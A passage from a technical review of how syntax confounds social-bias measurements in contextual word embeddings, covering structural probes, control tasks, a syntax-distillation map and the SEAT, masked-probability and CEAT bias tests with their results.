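| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
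| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

The fairest comparison is with the untrained layer, which mixes the vectors of surrounding words but has learned nothing about English. A probe on that layer gets 59.8% of the links right, largely because so many links join neighboring words. Training accounts for the other 23 points of BERT-large's score.

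The syntactic information is also compact. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but accuracy stopped rising once the rank of B reached 64 or 128. This rank doesn't show how much of the variation in the vectors is syntactic, because B can stretch any direction by any amount. A syntactic difference that is tiny in the original space can therefore be large after the mapping.

*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up study in which one linear probe recovered tree distances from a multilingual BERT in all the languages tested, so the tree structure is not tied to English vocabulary. A linear map may not be the best way to read this structure, however. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a later probe that reconstructed BERT's trees better in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which volume grows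 quickly with distance, as the number of branches in a tree does. Projecting out a linear subspace may therefore leave some syntax behind.

### Which layers hold the syntax

The best layers for the structural probe were a little past the middle of each model, layer 7 of 12 and layers 15 and 16 of 24. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran ten other tasks on every layer of BERT-base. Their probes read a single vector per sentence, the one for the marker that BERT places at the start of its input. The accuracies for six of the tasks were:

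| Task | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 93.9% | 96.2% (layer 3) | 69.5% |
| Top-level phrases of the parse tree | 63.6% | 84.1% (layer 7) | 76.5% |
| Sensitivity to word order | 50.3% | 87.0% (layer 9) | 86.4% |
| Subject singular or plural | 77.6% | 88.1% (layer 6) | 84.0% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.7% | 82.2% (layer 7) | 78.7% |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | 49.9% | 65.2% (layer 12) | 65.2% |

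BERT's layers fit only loosely into the pattern Jawahar and colleagues describe, with surface features in the low layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They class the grammatical number of the subject and object as semantic, yet probing accuracy for both peaks in the same layers as for phrase structure. Syntax also fades only slightly toward the end, so the embeddings in a bias study that uses the last layer still contain syntactic information.

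The same study includes a harder test, on subject–verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular noun "cabinet" stands between the plural subject and its verb. The probe had to predict whether the verb was singular or plural from BERT's vector for the verb's position, with the verb itself hidden. With no misleading noun in between, the score was 90.9% in layer 1 and 95.7% in layer 8. With one, it rose from 40.4% to 75.7% between the same layers. With four, even the best layer reached only 48.9%, no better than chance. Earlier work that Jawahar and colleagues cite found that BERT tracks agreement well in its own predictions, so the probe may be responsible for some of these errors.

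Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained a probe on the vectors of a word or phrase from layer 0, the input layer, and all 24 layers above it in BERT-large. The probe combined these vectors using a learned weight for each layer. The average of the layer numbers under these weights indicates where the useful information lies. They also trained one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score.

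Both measures gave the same order: part of speech first, then phrases, dependency relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across the network. But the two measures differed on depth. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. In their data, 89% of part-of-speech tags were correct at layer 0, before the model uses any context.

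The order is also an average over sentences. In one baseball report, a player "smoked Toronto in the playoffs". The probes first classified "Toronto" as a place, and switched to an organization, the team, only in layers where they had identified Toronto as the thing that was "smoked". Grammar and meaning affect each other within the network, so it is unlikely that any layer holds one without the other.

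### Subjects, objects and neighboring words

Testing for grammatical role requires a probe that predicts the labels on the links. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". They trained neural networks to predict such labels in eleven languages from the multilingual BERT vectors of a word and the word it depends on. Their baseline was fastText, a static embedding method related to word2vec.

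Pimentel and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty about the label remained. In English, the uncertainty was 4.48 bits without any vectors, 1.00 with fastText's static vectors and 0.45 with BERT's. They describe the gain from BERT as modest, because 0.55 bits is only 12% of the original uncertainty, and the gain was smaller in the other ten languages. For a bias study, it is more relevant that BERT's vectors removed 55% of the uncertainty left by the static vectors. The static vectors already account for whatever a word's identity reveals about its usual role, so the remainder is the part that can vary between two occurrences of "candidate". An earlier study, *What do you learn from context?* (2019), similarly found that contextualized models represent syntax strongly but improve comparatively little on a baseline without context in semantic tasks.

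A word's vector also carries information about the words around it. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) generated sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", and trained probes to predict a property of one word from the final-layer vector of another. For instance, a probe might use only the vector of "questioned" to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. The design ruled out clues in the words themselves. For this task, all verbs were in the past tense, which has the same form for singular and plural subjects. Probes trained on static GloVe vectors therefore scored at chance except when given the vector of the target word itself.

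In BERT, every word's vector carried strong information about the subject's number and about whether it was animate. The subject's own vector also revealed its gender almost perfectly ("waiter" or "waitress"), but the other words' vectors allowed only about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In GPT, an early OpenAI model that reads from left to right, every later word revealed the subject's gender almost perfectly, and ELMo encoded it strongly on the verb and the object. These patterns mostly persisted when extra phrases such as "who was hungry" separated the words.

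In "The waitress betrayed the judge", the vector for "judge" contains some information about the waitress's gender, which comes from the sentence rather than from a stereotype about judges. Confounders also spread this way. If the sentences about women more often have plural or inanimate subjects, that difference can enter the vectors of all the other words, even words whose own role is the same in both groups.

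### Has the probe just learned the task?

A probe trained on labeled examples may memorize them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to recognize the word "walk" and label it a verb without detecting anything about its role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo.

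| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score about the same on the real task, but the large network could memorize almost any labeling. One task was to find the word that each word depends on. Its random version gave every word a fixed rule: attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A network with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on this random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

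Control tasks also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read word identity more easily from the first layer and use it to guess the part of speech. This could also explain why probes find part of speech in BERT's early layers, though Hewitt and Liang did not test BERT.

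Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that learns the task and an embedding that encodes the property. In their view, an embedding encodes a property if knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of that reduction. They also see no reason to penalize probes for memorizing, since memorization is part of how people learn words. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and practically no two sentences get the same vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. They accept that a perfect probe would therefore tell us about English but not about BERT. They argue that researchers can still study how easy the information is to extract, but that the field needs a precise definition of ease of extraction.

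One candidate is description length, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses in place of accuracy. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings, and it penalizes probes that need more capacity or more data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also challenges control tasks, questioning the assumption that embeddings contribute nothing to the random task. Its probe, which prompts the language model for the label, scored 74.48% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests there suggested the opposite. Selectivity nonetheless remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents it as one.

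Whichever side is right, linear probes are preferable for measuring bias because many bias scores compare averages along a direction. Changing the mix of subjects and objects can shift those averages only if subject and object vectors have different averages. A linear probe can detect such a difference, while a large network may also detect complex differences that leave the averages unchanged. Training the probe on many occurrences of a single word also helps, because memorizing word identities is then useless. The probe could still memorize neighboring words, such as the verb "questioned" before "the candidate", so the test sentences should contain verbs that were absent from training.

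### Nonsense sentences

A probe could take another shortcut through word meaning, linking "nurses" to "help" because nurses often help people, without using the sentence's grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They took the test sentences of an English treebank and replaced as many words as they could with invented ones that looked English and had matching parts of speech and endings, which left the correct trees unchanged. They used 1,361 invented words and trained the probes only on normal sentences.

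"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" tested two probes on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using sentences in which made-up words replaced familiar ones. The structural probe is trained to predict the distances between words in a syntax tree. The perceptron probe has the same parameters but is trained to predict which words are linked. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by 15.4 percentage points on average when the words were made up. BERT still beat a baseline of static vectors plus word positions by 20.4 points, so a considerable part of its advantage did not depend on familiar words.

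The structural probe looked weaker. Its baseline was a fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the most common links in training sentences of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline in rank correlation fell by 53%, from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037 on nonsense. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

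Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The drop may come from the probes, which had learned to use meaning because it was available in training. A fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too few invented words for that. Invented words are also unfamiliar as well as meaningless, and BERT breaks words outside its vocabulary into fragments, so part of the drop could come from these odd inputs and not from the loss of meaning.

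They also point out that specifying an unlabeled tree takes little information. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or labels, and some are far more common than others. With directions and 36 possible labels, there are just over a billion.

A syntactic subspace learned from ordinary sentences can contain meaning, just as a gender direction learned from unbalanced sentences can contain grammar. Projecting out the structural probe's subspace to control for syntax may therefore also remove some of the association between "nurse" and helping or caring, which could be part of the stereotype. One alternative is to learn the probe's map from sentences that have the same structure but different words.

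### Probes in larger language models

Researchers studying larger models still use the structural probe and still ask what it detects. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) takes as established that language models form a subspace in which distances match the syntactic tree, but treats it as unclear whether probes find abstract syntax there or rely on heuristics and statistics. It evaluates the structural probe and a newer one under a range of linguistic conditions. The distance between two words in the sentence is an obvious candidate for such a heuristic, since linking each word to the next gets almost half of the tree right.

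*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a rank-64 probe on every layer. It then measures the probe distance between two chosen words, rather than scoring whole trees, and estimates how much that distance changes on average from one type of clause to another. A bias study likewise needs to estimate the size of a shift between controlled conditions. However, these distances are in the probe's stretched space, so the result would not carry over directly to a bias score in the original space.

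Houghton and colleagues measured effects in Pythia in a space much closer to the original one, and their results show that a small effect can still be recoverable. Grammatical role accounted for only a small part of the structure, but a probe could still detect it after the shared subject–object direction was removed.

### From recoverable syntax to a shifted bias score

Suppose the bias score is the difference between two groups' average coordinates along a unit vector g, such as the axis from strength to weakness in the "candidate" example. Let v be the average vector of the word as an object minus its average vector in other roles, and let p and q be the shares of objects in the two groups. If the effects add up, the difference in roles shifts the score by

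(p − q)(v · g)

In the "candidate" example, p − q was 0.4 and v · g was 2, so the shift was 0.8. If v has length 4, the cosine of its angle with the bias axis is 0.5. With a cosine of 0.1, the shift would be 0.16, and if v were perpendicular to the axis, the shift would be zero. A probe for grammatical role could be equally accurate in all three cases, because its accuracy depends on how far apart the roles are compared with the scatter around them, and not on the bias axis or the shares p and q. High accuracy therefore shows that syntax can shift a bias score, but it doesn't show how large the shift is.

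The risk is greater when the researcher learns the gender direction with a classifier. In the same example, with role shares of 70% and 30% and equal numbers of sentences from each group, a classifier that detects only grammatical role would identify the group correctly 70% of the time. This could realistically happen, because the probing results show that a classifier can read grammatical role from the vectors.

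Recovering information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Tenney and colleagues caution that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". Amnesic probing tests for use by removing a property and checking whether the model's predictions change. For a score computed directly from the embeddings, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. The researcher needs v · g, and can estimate it from occurrences of the same word in different roles, separately for sentences about women and sentences about men. A linear probe is most informative here when it fails, because if no linear classifier can beat chance at separating the roles, given enough data, their average vectors must be the same, and a different mix of roles cannot shift the score.

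## A learned map that keeps sentence structure and discards word meaning

A probe for grammatical role can find only the categories in its labeled sentences. In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) looked for structure without such labels. They trained a map that brings the vectors of words with the same function close together, whatever the words mean. A bias study instead needs vectors with the structure removed, but knowing where the structure lies might make it possible to subtract it.

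### "Neural networks" and "maple syrup"

Ravfogel and colleagues explain the goal with four sentences:

- Neural networks are interesting.
- I study neural networks.
- Maple syrup is delicious.
- John loves maple syrup.

The map should place "syrup" in the third sentence near "networks" in the first, because both are subjects, and "syrup" in the fourth near "networks" in the second, because both are objects. It should ignore the meaning that the two occurrences of "syrup" share. It should also make the relation between "maple" and "delicious" resemble the relation between "neural" and "interesting".

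### Building the sentence sets

Training such a map requires groups of sentences that share a structure but not a meaning. Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT to create these groups from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences. They went through each sentence from left to right, hiding one content word at a time and replacing it with a word of the same part of speech, chosen at random from BERT's 30 most likely predictions. Each new word stays in place while BERT predicts the next one, so the meaning can drift. A few dozen words, mostly function words, never change. One variant of "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" was "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created".

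The article reports six variants, but its printed groups contain the original and five variants, and Ravfogel and colleagues also gave five in a talk that November. Either way, the total was 900,000 sentences. Words in the same position in sentences of the same group count as corresponding words with the same function.

Jian and Reddy (2022) later used substitution in a different way in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, to extract parse trees from a language model's attention weights. Accuracy improved as they added substitutions.

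### The triplet loss

For ELMo, each word's input vector x is made by concatenating its vectors from the top two layers. For BERT-large, x is made by concatenating the word's vector from layer 16, one of the best layers for the structural probe, with the average of its vectors from all layers above the input. The language model stays frozen, and the map f is a single linear layer that reduces x from 2,048 numbers to 75.

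Training compares pairs of words, and each pair enters as a difference, f(x) − f(y). The anchor V_A is a pair from one sentence, such as "maple" and "delicious". The positive V_P is the corresponding pair from another sentence in the same group, and the negative V_N is a pair from a different group. The loss is

L = exp(d(V_A, V_P)) / [exp(d(V_A, V_P)) + exp(d(V_A, V_N))]

where d is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine. Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(d(V_A, V_N) − d(V_A, V_P))), so only the gap between the two distances matters. If the positive and the negative are equally far from the anchor, the loss is 0.5. With distances of 0.2 to the positive and 0.9 to the negative, it is 0.33. This ratio comes from Hoffer and Ailon (2014), in *Deep metric learning using Triplet network*, who used it to compare images.

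Most random negatives would be too easy to tell from the anchor, so for each anchor the procedure searches a batch of 500 pairs for the closest one from another group, called a hard negative. But pairs from different groups can have the same structure. If the anchor and its hard negative are both a subject and its verb, for example, the loss pushes apart two pairs that should be close together.

Because f is linear, f(x) − f(y) depends only on x − y, so anything that a sentence adds equally to all its words cancels out, and the loss doesn't penalize the map for keeping it. This matters for bias because Klafka and Ettinger found that information about a subject's gender spreads to other words in the sentence. To the extent that this information shifts all the words by the same amount, training can't remove it from the map's output.

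### Closer in function, less often the same word

To test the map, Ravfogel and colleagues ran an automatic parser on 400,000 unmodified Wikipedia sentences not used in training. They picked 400,000 occurrences of content words and found the nearest neighbor of each by cosine similarity, before and after applying the map.

| Nearest neighbor has the same | ELMo before | ELMo after | BERT before | BERT after |
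|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical function | 58.0% | 69.9% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
| Function of the word it depends on | 47.3% | 60.3% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| Full path to the top of the phrase tree | 16.6% | 25.3% | 14.6% | 22.1% |
| Word | 73.6% | 28.4% | 82.9% | 31.9% |

The scores before the map overstate how well ELMo's vectors capture grammatical function, because the nearest neighbor was usually the same word, and many words tend to have the same function wherever they appear. When Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the parts of speech with the most varied functions, ELMo's score for grammatical function fell to 50.9% without the map but only to 67.1% with it. A map trained on an ELMo with random weights reached 46.1% on all content words, worse than using no map, so the gain depends on what ELMo learned from text.

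The share of nearest neighbors that are the same word falls sharply, from 73.6% to 28.4%, but this overstates the loss of meaning because closely related words don't count as matches. In the published examples, the nearest neighbor of "projectile" changes from another "projectile" to "weapon", that of "DVD" from "DVD" to "album", and that of "secretary" (of state for Ireland) from "secretary" to "minister" (of a church). In each case, the map removes much of the word's identity but keeps some of its meaning.

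Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a standard parser on very few sentences, using different vectors as input. The labeled score is the share of words for which the parser correctly identifies both the word they depend on and the type of link.

| Parser input | 50 sentences | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 52% | 64% | 75% | 82% |
| ELMo, reduced by a matrix learned with the parser | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
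| ELMo, first 75 principal components | 55% | 65% | 73% | 79% |
| Correct parts of speech only | 60% | 65% | 71% | 75% |
| ELMo with the syntactic map | 61% | 70% | 76% | 83% |

With 50 sentences, the map scores 9 points higher than plain ELMo but only one point higher than a list of parts of speech. The result with 100 sentences is more convincing because the map leads every alternative by at least 5 points. With 500 sentences, the parser can find most of the structure in ELMo's vectors without the map.

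### What the sentence sets hold constant

The map treats whatever the members of a group share as structure, so its quality depends on BERT's substitutions. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may miss fine distinctions. "Ann tried to leave" and "Ann seemed to leave" have the same parts of speech, but "tried" describes something Ann does and "seemed" does not. If BERT swaps one verb for the other, the map learns to ignore the difference. Some substitutions fail outright, as when a sentence about giving "rollbackers the reviewer right" becomes "we're not getting to detroit wants the boat paid".

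Another concern is circularity, since BERT generated the training sentences for a map of its own vectors. The map worked about as well on ELMo, and the test sentences came from Wikipedia, which reduces this concern.

The groups also share more than structure, which is a bigger problem for bias research. Most variants of a sentence about a JavaScript library are still about software, so the map can treat topic as structure. The fixed words include "she" and "her", so the gender of a pronoun is constant within a group, and the map can use it to tell groups apart. BERT also conditions on these pronouns when it chooses the content words. A sentence with "her" that begins "Tegan is somewhat quiet" produced a variant that begins "daughter is increasingly pregnant". Another variant begins with "man", so the effect isn't uniform. But if BERT associates certain words with "she", those words will appear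 throughout the group, and the map will treat part of a stereotype as grammar.

The map's output is therefore poorly suited to measuring bias. The map is trained to discard the difference between "nurse" and "engineer", so a bias score near zero might only mean that the training worked. A higher score could come from topic, pronouns or leftover word meaning.

### Running the map in reverse

In their talk, Ravfogel and colleagues named the other direction as a reason to separate syntax from semantics: discarding the syntactic part would give vectors that don't change with syntax. Their experiments only keep that part. If W is the map's 75 × 2,048 matrix and its rows are independent, the reverse would be

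x′ = x − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wx

The subtracted term is the projection of x onto the 75-dimensional subspace that the map uses. Since Wx′ = 0, the map sends every x′ to the same point. A researcher could then compute a bias score from x′.

No published study appears to have measured social bias after removing syntax in this general way, so whether it would work is an open question. It might fail because the projection can leave part of syntax's effect in place. Suppose being a grammatical object shifts a word's vector by (1, 1), and word meaning varies widely along the second coordinate. The role can then be read most cleanly from the first coordinate alone. Projecting out that coordinate leaves a shift of (0, 1), so if the bias axis is the second coordinate, the role affects the bias score exactly as much as before. The real map might well behave like this, because its training discourages it from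 using directions in which word meaning varies, and an axis from strength to weakness is one such direction. Repeating the removal with newly trained classifiers, as iterative nullspace projection does, might remove more of the remaining shift.

The reverse map, like projecting out the structural probe's subspace, could remove too much. *Deep Subjecthood* (2021) reports that classifiers trained to separate subjects from objects in multilingual BERT relied heavily on meaning, especially on whether a noun was animate. Subtracting "subjecthood" could therefore also remove some of the association with agency. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) report a more hopeful result in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. They trained probes for several kinds of structure on BERT-large, using a shared set of perpendicular dimensions. The dimensions for distance in the syntax tree didn't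 overlap with those for a word's place in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. But WordNet doesn't record stereotypes, so the social associations could still lie in other dimensions.

### Related attempts to remove syntax

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) come closest to a test in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They studied vectors for whole sentences of at most ten words in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, then projected out the direction of that average from the sentence's own vector. This lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the sequence from 85% to 10%, while projecting out the average for a randomly chosen sequence lowered it only to 81%.

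How removing syntax affects meaning depends on the measure. The correct paraphrase of a sentence was among its three closest candidates 85% of the time before the removal and 90% after it. But when Acevedo and colleagues compared the nearest neighbors of sentences with those of their paraphrases, the match was clearly worse after the removal, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that removing syntax may also remove information such as a noun's position relative to the verb. The method also removes a different direction for each sentence pattern, so if a bias study's sentences about women and men have different patterns, the correction itself could create a gap between them. Using a single subspace for all sentences, as in the reverse map, avoids this.

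*Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021) had earlier averaged GPT-2's vectors over sentences with the same syntax. It treated what the average left out as semantics, but it aimed to explain brain scans.

In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) reused 200 of Ravfogel's sentence groups to test a different removal method. They clustered the embeddings and projected out the directions of greatest variation in each cluster. Afterwards, the nearest neighbors of periods, commas, "the" and "of" came less often from sentences with the same structure. On one benchmark, the correlation between BERT's similarity scores and human ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.66. However, the removed directions hold more than syntax, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to removing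 sentence structure.

Another option is to train a new model, as Huang, Huang and Chang (2021) did in *Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained a sentence encoder on paraphrases and penalized it if a classifier could recover the syntax. A probe for a sentence's top-level phrases still scored 67.2%, down from 80.1% for the original model. Even if the training removed more of the syntax, a bias score from this encoder would describe the new model, not the original.

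Removing a confounder first has a precedent in *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which removed the influence of word frequency from static embeddings before looking for the gender direction, and reduced gender bias much more than earlier methods did. Syntax is harder to isolate than frequency. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) raises the same concern about the verb "gave", whose vector may encode its usual sentence pattern as well as its meaning. The paper says this is difficult to control for and leaves it to future work.

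### Testing the reverse map

A fair test needs a case where the right answer is known. A researcher could write matched sentences about female and male candidates, with "candidate" as an object equally often in both groups, and measure the gap. The researcher could then add a known confounder by sampling the same sentences unevenly, so that "candidate" is an object more often in the group about women. With the numbers from the earlier "candidate" example, a successful projection would reduce the uneven gap from 1.3 to 0.5 and leave the balanced gap at 0.5. If the balanced gap fell to 0.2, the projection would be removing bias, and if the uneven gap stayed near 1.3, it would be failing to remove the syntactic difference between the groups.

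The sentence sets would first need "she" and "he", along with names, swapped at random within each group so that gender doesn't count as structure. Adding single words to the loss, alongside the differences, would expose whatever a sentence adds to all its words. Projecting out a random 75-dimensional subspace would show how much of any change comes from losing dimensions alone. Another test would compare the reverse map with a simpler method, which parses the sentences and compares candidates within each role without changing the vectors. The map's main advantage would be in cases where the parser's categories miss a structural difference that the language model encodes.

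## CEAT: measuring bias over thousands of sampled sentences

Another way to handle syntax is to leave the vectors unchanged and average a bias score over thousands of ordinary sentences, in the hope that differences unrelated to bias cancel out. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) does this using the score from WEAT, which checks whether one set of target words, such as male names, is closer than another to a set of attribute words, such as career terms. Earlier adaptations of WEAT used a few fixed sentences instead.

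### Words in bland templates

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT. It puts each WEAT word into templates that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there". The model turns each sentence into a single vector, and the WEAT formula compares the vectors. SEAT uses the vector for the marker that opens the input for BERT, and the average over all the words for ELMo.

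The templates control part of the grammar. All names go into the same kinds of sentence, so male and female names have the same grammatical roles. But attribute words need templates that suit their part of speech. For example, the pleasant word "love" appears in "There is love", while the unpleasant word "kill" appears in "That can kill". If the two lists contain different shares of nouns, adjectives and verbs, their sentence vectors will differ in syntax as well as in pleasantness.

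SEAT measured much less bias in newer models. For male and female names with career and family words, the effect size was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors but only 0.08 for BERT-large. May and colleagues warned against concluding that BERT was less biased, because some results made little sense. For example, tests comparing math with arts and science with arts should give similar results, but with BERT their p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14. May and colleagues suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for these models.

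ELMo's results were even stranger, but they came partly from a bug. Husse and Spitz (2022) reran the test in *Mind Your Bias* and found that the original code had retrieved ELMo's character embeddings instead of its word embeddings. With the correct vectors, ELMo's effect size for career and family changed from −0.38 to 1.38.

In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) kept the templates but compared the vector of the inserted word instead of the sentence vector. They argued that a sentence vector mixes the word with the rest of the template, which can hide bias. For BERT-base, the career and family test gave an effect size of −0.74 with sentence vectors and 0.67 with word vectors. Across all tests and models, 93 cases were significant with at least one kind of vector. Of these, 34 were significant only with word vectors, 24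 only with sentence vectors and 35 with both. The two kinds of vector therefore detect partly different things, and Tan and Celis recommend using both. They also report that no negative effect was significant, but their one-sided permutation test could not have detected one.

### Probabilities instead of vectors

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, avoided cosines altogether. BERT's training task is to predict hidden words, so its predictions can show which pronoun it associates with a job. The method hides the first word of "He is a programmer" and records the probability of "he" in that position. It then hides "programmer" as well and records the probability again, to correct for how common "he" is in such sentences. The association is

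log (probability of "he" with the job visible / probability of "he" with the job hidden)

and the bias score is this value for "he" minus the same value for "she". For example, suppose that showing "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of "she" from 0.3 to 0.2. The two associations are then 0.41 and −0.41, and the score is 0.81.

Both pronouns fill the same slot, so their grammatical role cannot differ. On each of five WEAT categories, the probability method gave significant effect sizes, from 0.85 to 1.13, while WEAT on BERT's vectors gave none. But the comparison was uneven because the probability method used a few common words such as "he", "men" and "black", while WEAT used names, and only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. The score also describes BERT's predictions, so it does not show how much of a word's vector reflects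 bias.

### How CEAT samples sentences

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced templates with real sentences. They retrieved sentences containing each WEAT word from 500 million Reddit comments from 2014. They then used ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2 to compute a contextualized embedding for every sampled occurrence, summing the layers for ELMo and taking the top layer for the others.

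CEAT randomly picks one occurrence of each target and attribute word, computes a WEAT effect size from the vectors of those occurrences, and repeats this 10,000 times. Sampling is necessary because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Just 20 words with two sentences each give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

CEAT produces a distribution of effect sizes for the same words in different contexts. Guo and Caliskan describe the earlier template scores as single samples from this distribution. They treat each draw of sentences as a study and summarize the distribution with a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from several studies. Under this model, the true effect differs from study to study.

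### Combining the effect sizes

Let ESᵢ be the effect size in draw i, Vᵢ its within-sample variance and N the number of draws. The calculation first gives each draw a weight Wᵢ = 1/Vᵢ and measures how far the effect sizes are spread around their weighted mean m:

Q = Σ Wᵢ (ESᵢ − m)²

If the true effect were the same in every context, Q would be about N − 1. Any excess indicates variation between contexts. The between-sample variance is

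σ² = (Q − (N − 1)) / c, where c = Σ Wᵢ − (Σ Wᵢ²) / (Σ Wᵢ)

or zero if this is negative. Each draw then gets a new weight, vᵢ = 1/(Vᵢ + σ²), and the combined effect size and its standard error are

CES = Σ vᵢ ESᵢ / Σ vᵢ

SE = √(1 / Σ vᵢ)

Suppose three draws give effect sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a variance of 0.04. Every Wᵢ is 25 and the mean is 0.5, so Q = 25 × (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) = 4.5, which is 2.5 more than the expected 2. Since c = 75 − 1,875/75 = 50, the between-sample variance is 2.5/50 = 0.05. Each draw then has a weight of 1/0.09, or about 11.1. The combined effect is 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.09/3) = 0.173. Ignoring the variation between contexts would give the same combined effect but a standard error of √(0.04/3) = 0.115, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

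With 10,000 such draws, the standard error would fall to 0.003, and even a combined effect of 0.01 would be significant. When Guo and Caliskan used 1,000 draws instead of 10,000, five tests lost significance, although no combined effect changed by as much as 0.1. Because every draw uses the same words, the p-value only tests whether the average for those words is exactly zero, not whether other names would give a similar result.

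The definition of Vᵢ adds to this problem. Guo and Caliskan use the variance of the association scores within a draw, which is the square of the denominator in the effect size. Meta-analyses normally use the sampling variance of the effect size, or how much it would vary if the study used other words. With eight words in each target set and no true effect, the sampling variance would be about 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. The variance of differences between cosines is usually far smaller. Using it changes the combined effect little, since the result is still close to a plain average, but the standard error then leaves out most of the uncertainty about the choice of words.

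### Results by model and test

These are some of the combined effects, with sentences sampled separately for each model. A positive number means the first group is closer to the first set of attributes.

| Target groups | Attributes | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
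| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Math / arts | Male / female terms | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Names of African American women / European American men | Stereotypes of each group | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
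| Names of Mexican American women / European American men | Stereotypes of each group | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.32 |

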